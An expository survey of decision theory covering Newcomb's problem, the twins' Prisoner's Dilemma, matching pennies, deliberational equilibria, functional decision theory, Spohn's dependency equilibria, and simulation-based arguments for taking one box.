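Defecting is better by 1,000 whatever the other prisoner does. Suppose the prisoners are psychological twins, so that each expects the other to make the same choice. Cooperating is then good evidence that the other prisoner cooperates, but it doesn't cause the other to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cooperating "auspicious but not efficacious" and gives the orthodox causal verdict, which is to defect.

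Lewis argued that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem, stripped of its inessential details. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the agent can't affect the prediction. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could be used to predict her choice. A good process would be to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

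He needn't be a good replica. Let a be her credence that he will choose as she does if she defects, and b her credence that he will if she cooperates. The news values are

V(defect) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − a)

V(cooperate) = 1,000,000 × b

so cooperating has the higher news value if the average of a and b is above 0.5005. Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems are "deplorably common in real life". He would defect however alike the prisoners were, because the other prisoner's choice would be the same whether or not he defected.

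Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepts that the two problems are the same only in some cases. Many prisoners have no reason to expect the other prisoner to choose as they do, and a predictor need not have a prisoner's preferences. Newcomb's problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma in Sobel's sense only if the predictor also prefers correctly predicting one box to correctly predicting two.

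Twins can face a problem even when neither act dominates. Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes two players who know that they are perfect duplicates in duplicate surroundings, in a deterministic universe. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other picks 1 | Other picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick 2 | 2 | 1 |

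If y is a player's credence that the other picks 1, then picking 1 is worth 2 − 2y and picking 2 is worth 1 + y. The two are equal, at 4/3, when y is 1/3. Yet the players know they will make the same pick, so the most either can get is 1, when both pick 2. But a player who is sure the other will pick 2 should pick 1 according to the causal formula. As in Ahmed's bets, the average gives weight to outcomes that the agent is certain she can't get.

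### Forecasts of forecasts

A twin's choice is easy to forecast from one's own, but an opponent who wants to outwit the forecaster is harder to predict. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each lay down a coin. Ann wins 1 if the coins show the same side, and Bob wins 1 if they don't.

Ann's states are "Bob shows heads" and "Bob shows tails". If h is her credence in the first, showing heads is worth h to her and showing tails is worth 1 − h, so she needs to know whether h is above 1/2. Suppose she leans towards heads. If Bob foresees this, he will show tails, so she should show tails. If he foresees that too, he will show heads, so she should show heads. This is where she started, and further forecasting repeats the same cycle.

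Ann and Bob can't both be infallible predictors who act on their predictions, because Ann's success would make the coins match and Bob's would make them differ. In other games, perfect mutual prediction is consistent. Fourny (2017) defines an equilibrium for players who predict one another perfectly, and proves that when it exists, it is unique and no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. In symmetric games, it coincides with Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", in which players assume that they will all choose alike and pick the best option on that basis, so they cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

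### Closing the regress

Skyrms avoids the endless chain of forecasts by letting the players deliberate in stages. According to Harper, he assumes that their initial credences and their rules for revising them are common knowledge: both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Ann can then work through Bob's calculation at each stage and use the result as her credence about his act, and Bob can do the same with hers. Both are in a deliberational equilibrium if and only if their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player's probability of heads is 1/2.

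They won't necessarily get there. Suppose Ann starts with a probability of 0.6 for heads and Bob with 0.5, and both use the Darwin rule.

| Stage | Ann shows heads | Bob shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.500 |

Ann's and Bob's credences circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. Ann has a definite credence about Bob at every stage, but further thought would always change it.

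Harper objects that even when the process settles, it can settle in the wrong place. In one of his games, the first player can take a safe option, A, or play L or R. If she doesn't take A, the second player chooses l or r without knowing whether she played L or R. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| L | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 |
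| R | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 |

If all the options start out equally likely, L and R are each worth 0.5 to the first player, so she moves towards A. L and R stay equally likely, so the second player remains undecided between l and r, and she ends up with 0.6. Harper thinks rational players would do better. Playing R makes no sense, because the best reply to it is r, which gives her less than A does. So if the second player gets to choose, he should infer that she played L and reply with l, which gives her 1. Harper wants the players to base their credences on such reasoning about the game instead of on an assumed starting point.

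Harper's own account, in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986), uses a different partition, whose cells are the other player's mixed strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a chance to each act, such as 0.7 to heads, so these cells specify chances, as Skyrms and Lewis wanted. Game theory already assumes that the chances don't depend on what Ann does. Her credence h is then the average of Bob's chance of showing heads across the cells, weighted by her credence in each.

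With these cells, an agent can be certain how her opponent will respond to her choice and still treat his act as fixed. Harper describes a game in which a player's first option gives her 3 if her opponent chooses B1 and 0 if he chooses B2, while her second gives her 10 if he chooses B1 and 2 if he chooses B2. She is sure that he will foresee her choice and make his best reply, which is B1 to her first option and B2 to her second. The first option therefore has a news value of 3 and the second only 2. But the second is better by 7 if he chooses B1 and by 2 if he chooses B2, so Harper says she should take it.

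In matching pennies, Harper lets Ann choose a mixture too. If she tosses a fair coin, she has an even chance of winning whatever Bob does. If she uses a biased coin and Bob foresees the bias, he can reduce her chance below 1/2. Harper assumes that a predictor can foresee which mixture she chooses but not how the coin will land. The even mixture then passes his test of ratifiability because, assuming she chooses it, no alternative looks better. If she cannot randomise, she has no ratifiable option. Harper calls such cases "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them.

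An equilibrium mixture is often not the only best reply, an awkward feature of this solution that Gibbard discusses in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. Once Ann's credence is 1/2, showing heads for certain has the same expected utility as tossing the coin or using any other mixture. Equilibrium therefore determines the weights for her two states, but expected utility gives her no reason to randomise.

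The economist Robert Aumann ends the regress without following the players' deliberation. As Skyrms presents his argument, each player will learn something privately before acting and is certain that she will then maximise expected utility. Skyrms proves that such a player already knows she will choose an act that is ratifiable for her now. If this is common knowledge and the players share the same initial credences, they are in a correlated equilibrium. Roughly, if someone drew a combination of acts at random from a known distribution and told each player only her own act, no player would gain by departing from it. The players can therefore be uncertain about each other without completing a chain of forecasts.

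All these accounts assume that the players know a great deal. If Ann doesn't know where Bob's deliberation starts, or whether he expects her to be rational, she can't derive her weight from his.

Her partition is still valid, because exactly one of "Bob shows heads" and "Bob shows tails" is true and she influences neither, even if she can't settle on a value for h. If h is 1/2, she can assign the weights but still doesn't know which cell is true, even if Bob's coin is already on the table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she doesn't need the weights, because defecting dominates.

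If Bob could see her coin before laying down his own, she would need different cells: he shows heads regardless, shows tails regardless, copies her, or does the opposite. These are dependency hypotheses in Lewis's sense, since they describe how Bob's act depends on hers. A twin who cooperates exactly when she does behaves like someone who copies her, although he can't see what she does. The main dispute is over whether "he does what I do" may count as a cell for her.

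### Dependence on a decision procedure

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares call the causal theorist's dependency hypotheses impoverished because they leave out how a prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. A good predictor of her choices must use a procedure much like hers. Two calculators that run the same program on the same input give the same answer, even if neither affects the other. Similarly, they say, if the agent's procedure led her to defect, her twin's procedure would lead the twin to defect too.

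Their remedy is functional decision theory, a successor to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory". The agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure had a certain output, and she supposes that every other instance of the procedure would have that output as well:

U(A) = Σ P(S/do(procedure outputs A)) × V(A and S)

This has the same structure as the interventionist formula, but she intervenes on the procedure instead of the act. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she therefore gives most of her credence to "full only if she takes one box", a cell to which Gibbard and Harper gave no credence. Taking one box is then worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000. She cooperates in the twins' case.

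Levinstein and Soares extend Death in Damascus to show that the problem lies in the states themselves, not in the probabilities assigned to them. Death is a perfect predictor, and the agent can now also climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth 1,000, climbing subtracts 1,001, and dying on Olympus brings a conversation with the gods worth 1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
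|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is waiting, she would do better in either city than on Olympus, so no standard causal theory allows the climb, whatever credences she ends up with. But she knows she will meet Death wherever she goes, so she would get 0 in either city and 500 on Olympus. Functional and evidential decision theory both favour climbing.

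The two theories differ when the correlation has nothing to do with the agent's procedure. Suppose there is a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 and explaining that he sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't. Once she has read it, paying is proof that she has no termites, so the news value of paying is −1,000 and the news value of refusing is −1,000,000. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore pay.

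Functional decision theory holds fixed whether she has termites, because that doesn't depend on how she decides. Let t be the probability that she has them. If her procedure is to pay when she receives such a letter, she gets one only when she has no termites, and her expected loss is 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t). If her procedure is to refuse, she gets one only when she has termites, and her expected loss is 1,000,000t. Refusing is better, and causal theorists agree. By the same reasoning, a smoker shouldn't give up cigarettes because of a gene.

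The theory still requires her to judge what depends on her procedure, and this is often unclear. In Egan's case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Levinstein and Soares usually take being a psychopath to consist in what one would do in various circumstances, so Paul's procedure determines whether he is one, and he shouldn't press the button. They acknowledge another reading, on which his condition is a separate fact that partly controls what he does, so he has to hold it fixed. Someone applying the theory has to choose between these models, much as Skyrms's agent has to choose her cells.

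A deeper difficulty is that logic determines a procedure's output on a given input. Supposing a different output means supposing something impossible, like 7 plus 5 making 13, and it isn't obvious what else would then be true. The theory also needs to specify how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together, since real twins and real predictors are never exact copies. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody has a full theory of either problem, though they think the answers are clear in their examples.

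### Why causal theorists resist

Causal theorists can reply that this kind of dependence isn't influence. Levinstein and Soares agree that the agent's choice has no physical effect on where Death is waiting. Lewis defined his cells by what depends *causally* on the agent's act, so he left out the other kind of dependence deliberately. If her twin is going to cooperate, it will be because of his own beliefs and character, and she would gain 1,000 by defecting.

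Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis failed to accept the force of his own points about replicas. Leslie imagines a double in the other half of the universe who is certain to do whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and grants that it isn't true causation, but considers it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

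Leslie's throw guarantees that his double throws, but the double's throw equally guarantees Leslie's. A causal theorist can say that what Leslie calls control is only excellent evidence, and that his throw makes no difference to whether the double's bird dies. This reply is harder to defend if determinism is true, because the causal theorist must then also evaluate acts that the past and the laws rule out. She therefore can't object to functional decision theory merely because it involves working out what would follow from an impossibility. She has to defend holding the double's act fixed rather than the match between the two acts.

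Using Newcomb's problem or the twins' case to settle this would beg the question. The Olympus case is a stronger challenge to causal theorists because climbing seems so clearly sensible. But it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where they already accept that someone who follows their advice will end up poorer.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a compromise, which is to keep causal dependence but have the agent evaluate policies, because predictors and simulations respond to how she would act in a given situation. She must then sometimes ignore what she has observed, which Barnett admits is counterintuitive.

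### Spohn's earlier decision

Wolfgang Spohn was a convinced two-boxer for decades, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, and that they can justify this without adding any new kind of dependence. He distinguishes the act from the decision, by which he means the agent's whole state of belief and desire as it leads to an intention. The decision causes the act and can have other effects.

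He explains this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone 10,000 dollars if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scan will reveal whether she has the intention. At noon she will have no reason to drink, since the scan is over. If she waits until then to decide, she can't sincerely intend to drink the night before. But if she makes up her mind before midnight and keeps to it, her decision causes both the result of the scan and the drinking, and it is worth making.

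Spohn draws Newcomb's problem in the same way:

decision → act

decision → prediction → contents

If the predictor reads decisions with 90% accuracy, then deciding to take one box is far better than deciding to take both, even on a strictly causal calculation. When Spohn removes the decision from the graph, an arrow from the act to the prediction remains. This arrow represents only that the act and the prediction have the decision as a common cause, not that there is backwards causation. Eells had also put the decision in his graph, but he placed the common cause before the decision, so the decision had no effect on the prediction.

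The obvious objection to Spohn's account is that people in Newcomb's problem usually decide in front of the boxes, after the predictor has finished. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to one box all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, just as people have long believed there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

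Spohn's argument for taking one box works only if the agent has no further decision to make when she reaches the boxes, which is a serious weakness. If she can still choose then, her earlier commitment is part of the past, and taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that causal theorists can recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, and still hold that taking only one afterwards is irrational. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* tries to stay closer to Nozick's story by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model, and it also concludes that the agent should take one box.

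Spohn had already applied the idea to games in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007). In a Nash equilibrium, a player's credences about the other player don't vary with her own act. Spohn lets them vary. Players are in a dependency equilibrium if every act with positive probability has the highest expected utility, where each act's expected utility is calculated conditional on that act.

In his Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and each thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the other will match her. Cooperating is then worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so this is a dependency equilibrium. There is another in which both players are certain to cooperate, and it is at least as good for both as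 any other dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium.

Dependency equilibria don't give Ann usable weights in matching pennies. If each player shows heads half the time, any correlation between the coins is allowed, so Ann may be certain to win, certain to lose or anything in between. Spohn also has to explain how each player's act can depend on the other's without a causal loop. He suggests that their decisions have a common cause, which leaves the players "entangled". He adds that they are free to break the entanglement, and that in the prisoner's dilemma they then defect. A causal theorist will ask why a player shouldn't break it, since she would get 3 instead of 2 if the other player still cooperated.

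### Being the simulation

In functional decision theory and Spohn's proposal, the agent's choice determines both her act and the prediction. In another approach, she influences only one of them but is unsure which. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation of the agent to see what she will do, and the simulated agent can't tell that she is simulated. Then anyone who seems to be facing Newcomb's problem should consider that she may be the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

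"Full" and "empty" are no longer suitable states, because she may influence which one holds. The states must instead specify whether she is the simulation and what is settled independently of her choice. The table gives the real player's winnings.

| | She takes one box | She takes both |
|---|---|---|
| She is simulated; the real player takes one | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| She is simulated; the real player takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
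| She is real; the box is full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| She is real; the box is empty | 0 | 1,000 |

Taking one box is better by 1,000,000 if she is simulated and worse by 1,000 if she is real. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give each possibility a credence of 1/2, so the expected advantage of taking one box is 500,000 − 500 = 499,500. She should take one box whenever her credence in being the simulation is above 1/1001. This is ordinary causal decision theory with cells that specify whether the agent is real or simulated.

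The agent's credence that she is being simulated is less obvious when the predictor is fallible. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he decides at random whether to fill the box, and if it lands tails, he simulates the agent and predicts whatever the simulation does. This resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" keep a credence of 1/2 in tails and divide it equally between being the real agent and being the simulation, so their credence in being simulated is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal credence to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulation after tails, so theirs is 1/3.

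With the usual payoffs, either credence supports taking one box, but the difference matters if the open box holds more. If it holds 400,000 dollars, an agent choosing a policy in advance would prefer taking one box, which yields 750,000 on average, to taking both, which yields 650,000. With a credence of 1/3, taking one box gains 333,333 and forgoes 266,667, so it is also the better choice by the causal formula. With a credence of 1/4, it gains 250,000 and forgoes 300,000, so taking both is better by that formula. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues use a general form of thirding, and they prove that under certain conditions it always permits the best policy in advance.

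Their method can also represent twins who don't simulate each other. In one example, Dorothea's twin, Theodora, must choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and her probability of cooperating is a certain cubic function of Dorothea's. Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's choices as if it came from three simulations of Dorothea, with Theodora following the majority 5/6 of the time. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so her credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

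The approach needs several assumptions. The simulated agent must care about the real player's winnings, not about what happens to herself. If she wants only money that she will live to spend, she gains nothing by filling the box. The twin's or predictor's behaviour must also vary continuously with the agent's policy, because in some problems where it jumps suddenly, no reasonable credences about which copy she is will always support the best policy. For a given policy, the copies must choose independently at random, so that one copy's act gives no further evidence about another's.

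The most doubtful assumption is that the prediction involves something the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with anything that is sure to act as she does, even if the predictor doesn't simulate her. This is plausible if the predictor runs a detailed simulation that reasons through the problem, but much less plausible if the predictor relies on a questionnaire or a DNA test, since neither produces anything that deliberates about which boxes to take. An agent who knows that the predictor uses such a method can be sure that she is the real player, and the causal argument for taking both boxes applies to her as before.
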